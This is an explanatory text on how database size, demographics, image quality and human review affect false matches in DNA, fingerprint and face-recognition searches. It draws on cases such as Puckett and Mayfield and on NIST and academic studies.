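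In 1972 a man killed Diana Sylvester, a nurse, in her San Francisco apartment. Police reopened the case in 2003 and found a slide with sperm from the attacker. Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010) reports that the sample was badly degraded and gave readings at only five and a half loci. California required seven for a database search, so the laboratory also used inconclusive readings, one of which had three possible interpretations. The search covered 338,000 convicted sex offenders and violent criminals and returned John Puckett, who was about 70 and was later convicted.

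The jury heard that a random person had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching. The judge did not let the defence say that the police had found Puckett through a database, or that multiplying this probability by the size of the database gave about 1 in 3. He called that figure "essentially irrelevant". During deliberations, the jurors asked how Puckett had become a person of interest, and the judge told them not to speculate. They convicted Puckett of first-degree murder, and he received a life sentence. One juror later said the 1 in 3 figure "would have changed a lot of things."

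Washington Monthly calls 1 in 3 the "actual chance of a false match", but it is the database size times the match probability (np), which gives the average number of chance matches when the source isn't in the database. Even that average is too high if we count only matches that could have led to a trial, because many people in a 2003 database were children in 1972 or not yet born.

The prosecutor gave the jury a more useful number when he argued that only eight or nine people in California could have left the sample, since the state had 18 million residents in 1972 and about half were men. If each of those nine million men was equally likely to have left it before the DNA match was considered, the posterior formula gives a probability of about 11% that Puckett was the source. A juror who took 1 in 3 as the chance of error would have put that probability at 67%.

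The other evidence therefore mattered a great deal. Three women testified that Puckett had sexually assaulted them in 1977, holding a knife or an ice pick and forcing them to perform oral sex, as Sylvester's killer had done. If that made him 100 times as likely as the average man to be the killer, the probability rises to 92%, and if it made him ten times as likely, the probability is 55%. However, none of the 26 fingerprints from the apartment were his. The judge also excluded evidence about the original lead suspect, an escaped mental patient who had committed a similar assault four blocks away two weeks earlier.

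Months after Puckett's verdict, the California Supreme Court ruled in *People v. Nelson* on another database match, this one in a 1976 murder. The profile covered 15 loci and its frequency was at most 1 in 930 sextillion (93 followed by 22 zeros). The court held that juries may hear how rare a profile is even when the match came from a database search, and quoted a legal treatise: "the database is not on trial. Only the defendant is." It left open whether a jury might also hear the figure multiplied by the size of the database. This database held 184,000 profiles, so the multiplied figure would have been about 1 in 5 quintillion, which would hardly have changed Nelson's verdict. The court noted that the multiplied figure might be informative in a case with a larger database and a more common profile. Puckett's trial had been such a case. A later challenge to the match statistics, in *People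 v. Turner* (FindLaw), also failed.

When courts or police recognised a chance match, the suspect usually had an exceptionally good defence. A six-locus search in Chicago in 2004 matched a woman who had been in prison when the burglary took place. In Ohio, a search using a profile with a frequency of 1 in 1.6 million matched Steven Myers, a tall, thin 25-year-old, to a burglary ten years earlier by a man whom the homeowner had described as short, stout and balding. Thompson reports that Myers spent seven months in jail before tests at more loci excluded him. Puckett could not request more tests because the original analysis had used up the sample. Known cases therefore can't show how often chance matches happen.

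### Counting pairs in Arizona

Puckett's lawyers also wanted to tell the jury about a finding from Arizona that they thought cast doubt on the match probabilities. The state's database held 65,493 profiles of 13 loci each, and comparing them all with one another turned up 122 pairs that matched at nine loci. Many people took this as proof that the published probabilities were wrong, because an analyst would normally say that two strangers match at nine given loci about once in billions of comparisons.

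The comparison paired everyone in the database with everyone else, rather than searching for one profile. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which for Arizona is 2,144,633,778. There are 715 ways to choose nine loci out of 13, so each pair had 715 ways to match at nine loci, giving about 1.5 trillion opportunities for a match in total.

Brenner (2007), in *Arizona DNA Database Matches*, calculates how many matches to expect. Two unrelated people match at a typical locus with probability 1/13.66, or about 7.3%. The probability that they match at nine particular loci and differ at the other four is

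(1/13.66)⁹ × (12.66/13.66)⁴ ≈ 1 in 22 billion

Multiplying by the 1.5 trillion opportunities gives about 68 pairs. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Loci that match | Pairs expected among unrelated people | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 68 | 122 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.0006 | 1 |

The nine-locus count is 1.8 times the expected number. Small errors in the rate for each locus could account for that, because the calculation multiplies nine rates together. If the average chance of a match at a locus were 7.8% instead of 7.3%, the expected number would be about 118.

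That adjustment doesn't explain the larger excess at ten or more loci. Relatives in the database probably do, because siblings match at many loci. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2014) reports that the pairs matching at 11 and 12 loci were later found to be siblings. Laurence Mueller, a biologist who has often testified for the defence, simulated databases of the same size and got a good fit when sibling pairs made up about 3% to 9% of the database (summarised in the University of Washington's *Matching and Partial Matching*).

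Other databases support the calculation. In an Australian database of 14,768 people, Bruce Weir found 7,323 pairs that matched at five loci, close to the number that standard methods predict. An Illinois search of about 233,000 profiles initially found 903 pairs that matched at nine or more loci, and Brenner's method predicts about 890.

The Arizona result therefore does not show that match probabilities are wrong by orders of magnitude. It also can't confirm a figure such as one in a quadrillion for a complete profile, because two billion pairs are far too few to test it, and it doesn't give the risk of a single search. On Brenner's figures, a typical nine-locus crime-scene profile would match an unrelated person in the Arizona database about once in 250,000 searches. But relatives make the risk higher, and some profiles are much more common than average. Todd Griffith, who directed the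 state's Phoenix laboratory, said a nine-locus match is "not necessarily absolutely the guy" (Death Penalty Information Center).

Even complete profiles can match by chance when a database contains enough pairs of people. Brenner estimates that a database of roughly 30 million unrelated people would contain about one pair with identical profiles at all 13 loci. The FBI increased the number of core loci in its national database from 13 to 20 in 2017.

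### Finding duplicates and comparing databases

Any organisation that looks for duplicates in its own records faces the same count. A licensing authority might compare all its photographs to find people who hold two licences, or a hospital might look for patients with two files. If the false match rate (FMR) is the same for every comparison, the expected number of false pairs is

false pairs = FMR × N(N − 1)/2

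Ten times as many records produce about 100 times as many false pairs. The number of real duplicates usually grows only in proportion to the number of records, so the share of reported pairs that are correct falls. The table assumes an FMR of one in a billion, one real duplicate pair per 1,000 records and a system that finds every real duplicate.

| Records | Real duplicate pairs | False pairs | Share of reported pairs that are correct |
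|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 50,000 | 17% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 5 million | 2% |

To keep the share of correct pairs steady as N grows, the operator has to lower the FMR in proportion to 1/N. If the number of false pairs must stay steady, for instance because the number of reviewers is fixed, the FMR has to fall in proportion to 1/N². On the exponential model of scores, this stricter requirement raises the threshold T by twice as much as a single search would need.

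Comparing a database of N₁ profiles with another of N₂ profiles takes N₁ × N₂ comparisons. European countries began doing this under the 2005 Prüm treaty, which lets police search one another's DNA databases automatically. The rules that followed accepted a match at six loci, the number in Easton's case. If one country searched another's database of a million people for matches to 10,000 unsolved crime-scene profiles, each as rare as the Bolton profile, the 10 billion comparisons would yield about 270 chance matches.

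Chance matches occurred at six loci, and laboratories had to test more loci to tell them from real ones. In 2009 the European Union extended its standard set from seven loci to twelve, which reduces chance matches between complete profiles to almost none. But old samples often can't be retested at the new loci, and damaged ones may never give results at all twelve. Partial profiles were already a problem in searches within one country. The British Home Office reported that 27.6% of the matches from searches of its database between 2001 and 2006 were to more than one person, largely because many crime-scene profiles were incomplete.

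### Cut-offs for the size of the database

A laboratory can require stronger matches when it searches a larger database. Gill, Hicks and colleagues (2018), in *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics*, explain that with a likelihood ratio of around a billion in a database of several million people, a search typically leaves one candidate or none. Partial profiles with lower ratios may leave several. Gill and colleagues leave each laboratory to set its own cut-off according to the size of the database, the relevant population and the seriousness of the crime, since following up candidates costs money. If the police search only the part of the database that covers one city, they may consider a much lower ratio.

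The reasoning applied earlier to a model that shows "99%" gives a bound on chance matches for any cut-off. Let x be the lowest likelihood ratio (LR) that the laboratory reports, and let r stand for any comparison result with a ratio of at least x. Adding up over all such results gives

P(LR ≥ x | not the source) = Σ P(r | not the source) ≤ Σ P(r | source) ÷ x ≤ 1/x

expected chance matches among N people who are not the source ≤ N/x

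Searching a database of five million people with a cut-off of a billion gives at most 0.005 chance matches on average. A laboratory that ran 10,000 such searches a year would get at most 50 chance matches a year on average. With a cut-off of a million, the average could be as high as five for a single search.

The bound needs no assumption about how scores are distributed or whether comparisons are independent. For a complete DNA profile from one person, the likelihood ratio is 1/p and the bound equals np, the figure whose use in court the statisticians dispute. The bound can be much too cautious for systems that produce scores. On the invented face-recognition scale used earlier, a score of 9 has a likelihood ratio of about 3.8 million, so the bound allows an average of about three chance matches in a gallery of 12 million. The actual average is 0.012.

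The bound holds only if the likelihood ratios are right for the people in the database. Laboratories usually calculate them for unrelated people. In an example from Thompson, the chance of sharing a complete profile is 1 in 250 billion for an unrelated person but 1 in 81,000 for a sibling. A cut-off of a billion would not exclude a sibling who shared the profile, or prevent false matches caused by laboratory mistakes. In Washington State, a search in an old rape case matched someone who would have been a toddler at the time. The laboratory had accidentally contaminated the evidence with that person's sample, which it had used for training.

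The FBI limits which crime-scene profiles laboratories can search for in its national database. A partial or mixed profile must have a match rarity of at least 1 in 10 million, meaning that at most one unrelated person in 10 million would fit it. Thompson's examples in the table show why this is useful. All four samples could have come from the same person, and the last column multiplies Thompson's frequencies by eight million, roughly the size of the national database when he wrote.

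| Crime-scene sample | Unrelated people who fit | Expected chance matches among 8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Complete profile | 1 in 250 billion | 0.00003 |
| Partial profile | 1 in 2.2 million | 3.6 |
| Mixture of two or more people's DNA | 1 in 790,000 | 10 |
| Very incomplete profile | 1 in 16,000 | 500 |

Only the complete profile meets the rule. Puckett's profile, with a random match probability of 1 in 1.1 million, would not have met it either, although it satisfied California's minimum number of loci. Rarity is a better criterion than the number of loci, because a mixture can have readings at all 13 loci and still fit thousands of people.

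But 1 in 10 million is also a fixed threshold. With eight million people in the database, a profile that just meets it returns 0.8 chance matches on average. With 14 million, the same profile would return 1.4. Setting the minimum rarity at ten times the size of the database would keep the average at 0.1 or below as the database grew.

When a search finds a candidate match, the laboratory also goes through a confirmation procedure, according to the FBI's *CODIS and NDIS Fact Sheet*. Daily Journal's *Guilt by the Numbers* reports that a weekly search in California gave analysts up to 50 potential matches, of which they confirmed about nine in an average week. Confirmation catches errors in the stored profile, but it can't detect a chance match unless the crime sample yields further loci. A new sample from Puckett, for example, matched because it was the same man's DNA. The European Network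 of Forensic Science Institutes therefore advises database managers to calculate how many chance matches to expect and to include a warning when they report a match.

### E-values in biology

Biologists build the size of the database into the number they report. When they find a new gene or protein, they use programs such as BLAST to search public databases for similar sequences, which may share an evolutionary origin with it. The program lines up the new sequence with stored ones and scores each alignment. It then reports an E-value, the number of alignments with at least that score that a search of this size would produce by chance:

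E = K m n e^(−λS)

Here m is the length of the new sequence, n is the total length of the database sequences and S is the alignment score. K and λ are constants that depend on the scoring system and on how common each letter is in the sequences. The formula has the same form as N × FMR with an exponential tail, except that N, the number of entries, is replaced by the number of possible starting points for an alignment, roughly m × n.

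Programs also report a bit score, S′, which puts all scoring systems on one scale:

S′ = (λS − ln K) ÷ ln 2, so E = m n ÷ 2^S′

Suppose a protein of 300 amino acids has an alignment with a bit score of 40 in a database of a billion amino acids. The E-value, the number of alignments expected by chance with at least that score, is about 0.27, so chance could easily explain the match. In a database 100 times larger, the E-value is 27. A biologist who kept a fixed cut-off of 40 bits would therefore expect 100 times as many chance alignments. A biologist who instead required an E-value of 0.01 would need a bit score of about 45 in the smaller database and 51 in the larger one, and the program would make that adjustment automatically.

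However, the E-value for the same two sequences rises as the database grows. A result that passed the cut-off one year may fail it a few years later, although the sequences are still equally similar. Bit scores don't change with database size, so biologists often publish both. The formula also assumes that unrelated sequences resemble random strings of letters. Real sequences contain repetitive stretches that score highly against each other, much as lookalikes do in a face search, so programs often mask them before searching.

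An E-value is the expected number of chance matches, like np, and does not account for how likely the database was to contain a true relative before the search. Suppose a laboratory searches for 1,000 new proteins and keeps every alignment with an E-value of 0.01 or less, which yields about ten chance matches. If the search also finds real relatives for 500 of the proteins, about 2% of the matches are wrong. If the proteins come from a little-studied organism and only five have relatives in the database, two-thirds of the matches are wrong at the same cut-off.

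## Why one threshold gives different error rates for different people and photographs

The formula N × FMR uses one false match rate (FMR) for every comparison between different people, but the actual rate depends on who the two people are and how clear the photographs are. At the same threshold T, an algorithm can falsely match two elderly women from one country about 200 times as often as it does two young men from another.

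### A separate rate for each pair of groups

NIST replaces the single rate with a table. A tester divides people into groups, for example by sex, age and region of birth, and measures FMR_ij, the rate at which a probe from group i falsely matches an entry from group j. If the gallery holds n_j entries from group j, a non-mated search for someone in group i has a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of

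FPIR_i = 1 − Π (1 − FMR_ij)^(n_j) ≈ Σ FMR_ij n_j

The product and the sum run over all the groups in the gallery. This is the same binomial model, but each group has its own rate and number of entries.

In an example from NIST, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Two women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, two men once in 10 million, and a woman never matches a man. The shortcut then gives:

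- for a woman who is not in the gallery, 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 (0.18 by the full formula)
- for a man who is not in the gallery, 80,000 ÷ 10 million = 0.008

Women make up only a fifth of the gallery, but a search for a woman is over 20 times as likely as a search for a man to raise a false alarm. The two false alarm rates would be equal only if the gallery held 100 men for every woman.

The number of false alarms also depends on whom the operator searches for. Multiplying each group's FPIR by its number of non-mated searches gives the totals below. The first row is NIST's, and the other two use the same algorithm, threshold and gallery.

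| Non-mated searches | False alarms for women | False alarms for men | Overall FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 women, 1,000 men | 200 | 8 | 10.4% |
| 100 women, 1,900 men | 20 | 15 | 1.8% |
| 1,900 women, 100 men | 380 | 1 | 19% |

An operator who tested this system on a mostly male crowd at a football ground would see a false alarm rate of about 2%. In a shop whose customers are mostly women, the rate would be ten times that. The first row averages one false match per million comparisons, so an operator relying on the average would expect a false alarm in 10% of searches, regardless of the person. That is about half the true rate for women and more than ten times the true rate for men.

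NIST describes two simpler cases. If every pair of groups has the same rate, the formula reduces to N × FMR and the make-up of the gallery doesn't matter. Specialists widely consider this true of fingerprints and irises. In the other case, false matches happen only within groups, at the same rate f for each, so FPIR_i = f × n_i. In a gallery of 90,000 men and 10,000 women, a search for a man would then raise nine times as many false alarms as a search for a woman, even though a one-to-one test would show the same false match rate for both.

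Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) call this the "watchlist imbalance effect" in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*. They tested the formula on photographs of about 13,000 people with ArcFace, an open-source algorithm. Women falsely matched other women almost four times as often as men matched other men, and mixed pairs matched at roughly a tenth of the rate within groups. With equal numbers of men and women in the gallery, women had more false alarms, and adding women widened the gap. When the gallery was 75% male, the two false alarm rates were nearly the same, and when it was 90% male, men had more false alarms. The formula somewhat overestimated the rates but closely predicted the ratio between them.

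With the rates rounded to 4 for two women, 1 for two men and 0.1 for a mixed pair, men and women would face equal false alarm rates in a gallery that is about 81% men. Police galleries often hold far more men than women, so this algorithm might produce similar false alarm rates for both sexes there, but in a driving licence database women would face more false alarms than men.

### Rates that NIST measured at a fixed threshold

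NIST measures the false match rate (FMR) within groups by comparing good frontal portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. It uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which the records lack. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, each algorithm's threshold is set to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000.

For an Innovatrics algorithm from March 2023, NIST measured an FMR of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. If a gallery holds 100 Nigerian women over 65, a search for another woman from that group has about a 75% chance of raising a false alarm. If it holds 100 Polish men aged 20 to 35, a search for another man from that group has a 0.6% chance. An operator who relied on the overall rate would expect 0.3% in both cases.

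NIST finds that most algorithms produce more false positives for Asian and African people, women, the old and the very young, though there are exceptions. Poor photography can't explain these gaps, because the portraits are good. NIST attributes false positives mainly to faces that really are similar, and says that a group's rate can rise if the developer's training data include too few people from it. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training matters a great deal.

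The gaps in error rates between groups vary a lot from product to product. In its search test, NIST uses a gallery of about 350,000 people from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and eastern Europe. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for eastern European women who are not in the gallery raise a false alarm, then applies that threshold to everyone.

| Algorithm | Largest gap that NIST points out | FPIR for the worst-off group |
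|---|---|---|
| First | East Asian women, about 200 times the rate for eastern European women | about 40% |
| Second | West African women, about 19 times | about 4% |
| Third | no group above 3 times | at most 0.6% |

Most of the difference between the first two algorithms comes from the make-up of the gallery, which holds 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 eastern European and 10,675 West African women. NIST estimates the underlying FMR by dividing each FPIR by the number of gallery entries from the same group. This changes the gap of 200 to about 60 and the gap of 19 to about 50. Because the search results depend on the gallery's make-up, NIST warns that they don't carry over to other galleries. A buyer can use them to compare algorithms but not to predict false alarms.

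The estimate fails for algorithms that keep FPIR constant as the gallery grows. NIST notes that these algorithms also narrow the gaps between groups, but only a search test can show by how much.

Misses vary less between groups than false alarms do, and NIST traces much of the variation in misses to photography. For example, underexposure hides detail in darker faces, and a camera at a fixed height captures very tall or short people at an angle. Setting a separate threshold for each group is one possible response to differences in either error rate, though it creates other problems.

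### Twins

In the group formula, an enrolled identical twin counts as a group of one with an FMR close to 1, however large the rest of the gallery is.

According to Grother, 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, compared with 0.5% in West Africa and 0.3% in East Asia. If a gallery covers a random 14% of the US population, about 0.1% of the people outside it have an identical twin inside it. False matches between twins would be enough to reach an operator's FPIR target of 0.1%, without counting any between unrelated people. A licence database that covers 80% of the population would reach an FPIR of nearly 0.6% from identical twins alone.

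Fraternal twins are more common, at 2.4% of Americans. Algorithms often confuse those of the same sex, who make up 58% of fraternal pairs. The rate of fraternal twin births has nearly doubled since 1980, so the problem is growing. Relatives also tend to live near one another, so searches against a local watchlist probably involve more of them than random enrolment would suggest.

### How poor photographs change the scores

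Some critics say that NIST tests with unrealistically good images. NIST answers that large gaps in false matches appear even with good photographs. It agrees that poor photographs raise the miss rate, but says their effect on false matches depends on the algorithm and that nobody has fully measured it. Published experiments seem to conflict on whether poor photographs increase or decrease false matches.

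Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, blurred and shrank probe photographs from a collection of mugshots and searched for them in a gallery of clear ones. Every probe had a true match in the gallery, and the top-ranked entry counted as the result, with no threshold. The search put the wrong person first for more than 1% of women when the probes were heavily blurred, and for more than 10% when the face measured only 28 by 28 pixels. The gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African-American and white people. With all three algorithms tested, poor quality lowered the scores of true matches but hardly changed the highest score for a wrong person.

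In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated synthetic faces and used ArcFace, at the threshold its developers recommend, to search a gallery of 167 of them. About half the probes had a true match in the gallery. False positives peaked when the photographs were near their original quality and fell as blur increased or resolution dropped, while misses rose steeply.

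The two results fit together because one experiment had a threshold and the other didn't. On the invented scale used earlier, the highest wrong score in a gallery of 12 million is about 7, and T has to be 10.1 for an FPIR of 0.1%. Suppose blur lowers the score of the true match and leaves the wrong entries where they were:

| Probe | True match scores | Highest wrong entry scores | Top-ranked entry | Result with T at 10.1 |
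|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 14 | 7 | right person | right person |
| Blurred | 9 | 7 | right person | no match |
| Badly blurred | 6 | 7 | wrong person | no match |

An investigator who always looks at the top entry gets a wrong name from the badly blurred photograph, while a street camera with a strict threshold raises no alert. Bhatta and colleagues call the wrong name a false positive identification, but it is a miss under the definitions used here.

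However, a threshold doesn't always prevent false matches when images are poor. Cuellar and colleagues found more false positives when contrast was low or brightness too high. Grother shows photographs of two different people getting a high score when one photograph is only 32 by 24 pixels. Grother also shows that false matches and misses both increase as the head turns away from the camera. In such cases the algorithm may be responding to features of the image that have little to do with the face.

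Cuellar and colleagues also found that Black women had the most false positives. As image quality fell, the gap between them and other groups shrank, but the differences between groups in missed matches grew. The faces were synthetic and another program had labelled their race and sex, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

They conclude that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even in the worst conditions they tested. They support this partly with a table comparing a false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition with 0.1% for fingerprint examiners. But the face recognition figure is for a single comparison. At that rate, when a database of a million people is searched for someone who is not in it, 63% of searches return a false match.

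Ageing also lowers the scores of true matches, mostly for people photographed as children. Grother reports a test in which NIST searched a gallery of 1.6 million people with a Clearview AI algorithm from 2024. The algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had been enrolled ten years earlier as young teenagers. Some other algorithms did much better, and recognition was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60.

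### A best threshold that moves with the photograph

*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the best threshold shifts as the gallery and the quality of the probe image change. The probes were mugshots of 2,123 Black men, each in four versions: the original, a blurred copy, and copies shrunk to 18 by 18 and 14 by 14 pixels. In the smallest, the eyes are about five pixels apart. The researchers searched each version against nine galleries of 2,500 to 12,926 people, with one to four photographs per person, for a total of 36 conditions. They used AdaFace, an algorithm designed to handle poor images.

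For each condition, the researchers found the threshold T at which mated and non-mated searches had equal error rates. It ranged from 0.519, for original photographs and four enrolled images per person, to 0.296, for the smallest photographs and 2,500 people. Operators can't adjust T this way, because they would need to know which searches have a true match. They have to choose a value in advance, so the researchers also tested a fixed T of 0.495, the best value for original photographs in a gallery of 12,926 people with two images each.

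The table gives the results for that gallery. A search counts as accepted if its highest score reaches T, whoever the top entry is.

| Probe | Best T | Mated searches accepted, T fixed at 0.495 | Mated searches accepted, best T | False alarms, best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.495 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Blurred | 0.368 | 33.0% | 91.1% | 9.0% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 0.373 | 33.0% | 89.5% | 10.8% |
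| 14 by 14 pixels | 0.322 | 0.9% | 64.4% | 34.9% |

In all nine galleries, the fixed threshold accepted between 0.6% and 1.7% of mated searches with the smallest photographs. It raised no false alarms on the degraded images. An operator who tracked only false alarms would not notice that the system missed almost everyone in the smallest photographs.

A system could in principle measure image quality and set the threshold T to match. The best thresholds for the original, moderately degraded and most degraded images don't overlap, and blurring and shrinking of similar severity needed nearly the same threshold. Bhatta and colleagues noted in 2023 that blur and resolution are easy to estimate. However, Pangelinan and colleagues consider it infeasible to recalibrate for every combination of photograph, gallery and population. Even with the best threshold, about a third of searches with the smallest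 photographs go wrong.

In this experiment, photograph quality mattered far more than gallery size, but the range of sizes was narrow. With the smallest photographs, the best T rose from 0.296 to 0.322 as the gallery grew from 2,500 to 12,500 people, or about 0.011 per doubling. If that rate held, growing the gallery to 12 million would raise the best T by about another 0.11. The best T differed by about 0.17 between the original and worst photographs, so at national scale size might matter almost as much as quality. This is a rough extrapolation, and Pangelinan and colleagues leave the question open.

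### Agreement between matchers

Pangelinan and colleagues propose doing without a threshold. They ran every search through ten copies of AdaFace, each trained from different random starting values, and accepted the result only if all ten put the same person first. The idea is that a true match should come top for every copy, while in a non-mated search each copy tends to pick out a different lookalike. For the same gallery as before:

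| Probe | Mated searches accepted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 6.1% |
| Blurred | 86.3% | 2.7% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 84.2% | 3.3% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | 33.0% | 1.6% |

With degraded photographs, the rule was right about as often overall as the ideal threshold. It missed more true matches but raised far fewer false alarms. It was also better at naming the right person. With the smallest photographs, the true match ranked first in at least 97% of the mated searches the rule accepted, compared with 66% to 84% for the ideal threshold.

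Those percentages leave out non-mated searches, so the share of hits that are correct again depends on the prior. If a crime-scene photograph of the worst quality has a 30% chance of a true match in the gallery, about 87% of the hits from the agreement rule would be correct, compared with roughly a third from the ideal threshold. For clear photographs of passers-by, one in 10,000 of whom is on a watchlist, fewer than 2 in 1,000 hits from the rule would be correct, compared with about 50 in 1,000 with T at 0.495. The rule therefore suits investigators with poor images better than cameras that scan crowds.

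With only two copies, the rule accepted more than half of the mated searches with the smallest photographs, but false alarms rose to about a quarter of non-mated searches or slightly more.

All the photographs show Black men, so the experiment doesn't test whether the rule works equally well for other groups. It damages the images artificially, in one way at a time, while real footage combines blur with shadow, odd angles and partly hidden faces. The ten copies have the same design and training photographs, so they may share weaknesses. All ten would probably rank an enrolled identical twin first, and might do the same with an unrelated lookalike in a gallery of millions.

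In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) use a different signal that needs only one matcher. If the top entry is the right person, that person's other enrolled photographs should also rank near the top. A lookalike's other photographs should rank lower, because the resemblance may come from an expression or the lighting in one picture. They trained a small neural network to tell these cases apart using the ranks of three more photographs of the top-ranked person. The method worked with recent algorithms, even on degraded images, but much less well with the older FaceNet. It also needs at least four photographs of each person, which many galleries don't have.

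With clear photographs, when the top two results were pictures of the same person, about 85% of searches had a true match in the gallery. Half of all searches in that test had a true match, so the likelihood ratio is only about 6. If a search started with a 1% chance of having a true match, this result would raise that chance to about 5%.

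## What human review of search results can and cannot correct

Most operators rely on a human reviewer to reject a search's false matches. This is harder than telling two ordinary strangers apart, because the search returns the strangers in the gallery who most resemble the probe.

### Why reviewers get the hardest comparisons

Two strangers chosen at random usually differ in some obvious way, such as age or sex, but the top-ranked stranger in a search of a million people is the one the model scored as most similar to the person being searched for. An examiner's error rate on random pairs is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on search results.

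Candidate lists are harder to review when the gallery is larger, because the number of strangers above any given score grows in proportion to gallery size. The twelfth-ranked stranger from a gallery of 12 million scores about as high as the top-ranked stranger from a gallery of 1 million. An examiner reviewing the top 50 candidates from the larger gallery therefore has to reject about a dozen faces at least as similar to the probe as the best wrong candidate from the smaller one.

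If the operator uses a threshold T, reviewers' comparisons get harder only when T is raised as the gallery grows, because then the only wrong candidates that score high enough are twins, siblings and the closest lookalikes. If T stays fixed, reviewers get more wrong candidates as the gallery grows, but the average one is no harder to reject.

In the earlier street example, cameras correctly flagged 95 people on a watchlist and wrongly flagged about 1,000 others. If a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones, 63% of the accepted alerts are correct, up from 8.7% before review. But if the 5% figure comes from tests on random pairs, and the reviewer accepts 20% of the lookalikes that the search flags, the share reaches only 30%.

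### Faces and fingerprints from candidate lists

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. For each probe, participants saw the eight most similar photographs from a gallery of over a million. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, finding the right person roughly 70% of the time.

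*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2018 study in which Heyer and colleagues gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners raised more false alarms and found fewer true matches. Detroit police arrested the wrong man, Robert Williams, after an examiner picked the ninth of 243 candidates.

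In 2024, Clothier and colleagues found that reviewers did worse with lists from newer, more accurate algorithms, whether or not the right person was on the list. The wrong candidates on those lists looked more like the probe. Still, this doesn't make older algorithms a better choice, because they more often leave the true match off the list.

Fingerprint examiners make few false matches on average. In 2011 Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners pairs of prints that included lookalikes from a search of the FBI's database, and the examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs from different people. Koehler and Liu (2021), in *Fingerprint error rate on close non-matches*, report much higher false-match rates on two especially similar pairs in a proficiency test for 125 fingerprint agencies. False matches made up 17 of 107 answers (16%) on one pair and 27 of 96 (28%) on the other.

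These figures are compatible, because the first is an average over many pairs and the second comes from two unusually hard ones. Hicklin and colleagues (2025) repeated the broader test using results from the FBI's current, larger database. Examiners wrongly matched 0.2% of the pairs from different people, and one participant made most of those errors. So accuracy has not generally collapsed as databases have grown. The danger is that a larger database is more likely to produce one of the rare pairs that would mislead many examiners.

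### The Mayfield error

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI, which searched a database of tens of millions of people. The search returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon.

An FBI examiner concluded that Mayfield had left the print, and two colleagues agreed. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A fourth, court-appointed examiner also matched the print to him. On the same day, when Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

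In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the US Justice Department's Inspector General reported that Mayfield's print resembled the print on the bag in up to ten points of detail, which is very unusual for prints from different people. The Inspector General linked this to the search itself, because a program looking for the most similar prints in an enormous database can find a confusingly similar one from a different person.

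Despite the resemblance, the Inspector General faulted the examiners for reasoning in a circle. After finding the first similarities, they used Mayfield's clear print to "see" further details in the blurred one. They also explained away differences that should have ruled him out. The second examiner knew the first one's conclusion before starting. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's Muslim faith did not cause the original error but probably made the examiners slower to reconsider it.

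### What better review achieves

Examiners can prevent the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case by recording the features visible in the crime-scene print before looking at a candidate's print. The FBI adopted this practice after the error. Any feature the examiner adds later can then be identified in the record, and a court can ask where it came from.

Hiding the ranking from examiners also helps. Dror and colleagues (2012) inserted altered candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, moving the true match to different positions. Examiners were more likely to make false matches near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. A laboratory can shuffle the candidates and hide their scores until the examiner has reached a conclusion. The score still matters for the final probability, but the laboratory can add it afterwards as a separate likelihood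 ratio.

A second reviewer helps most when they don't know what the first one decided. Ulery and colleagues compared different examiners' independent answers on the same pairs and found that a second opinion would have caught every false match in the test. This protection is weaker for hard pairs. If 28% of agencies wrongly match a pair, two independent agencies will both do so about 8% of the time, whereas multiplying average error rates of 0.1% would suggest one time in a million.

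Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested specialists and students on 20 difficult pairs of faces. They measured accuracy as the probability that a participant rates a same-person pair as more alike than a different-person pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.93 for forensic facial examiners and 0.68 for students. Combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements. In a search, though, the algorithm has already selected the candidate because the candidate scored highly. A reviewer who treats that score as a second opinion counts it twice, so the second opinion should at least come from a different algorithm.

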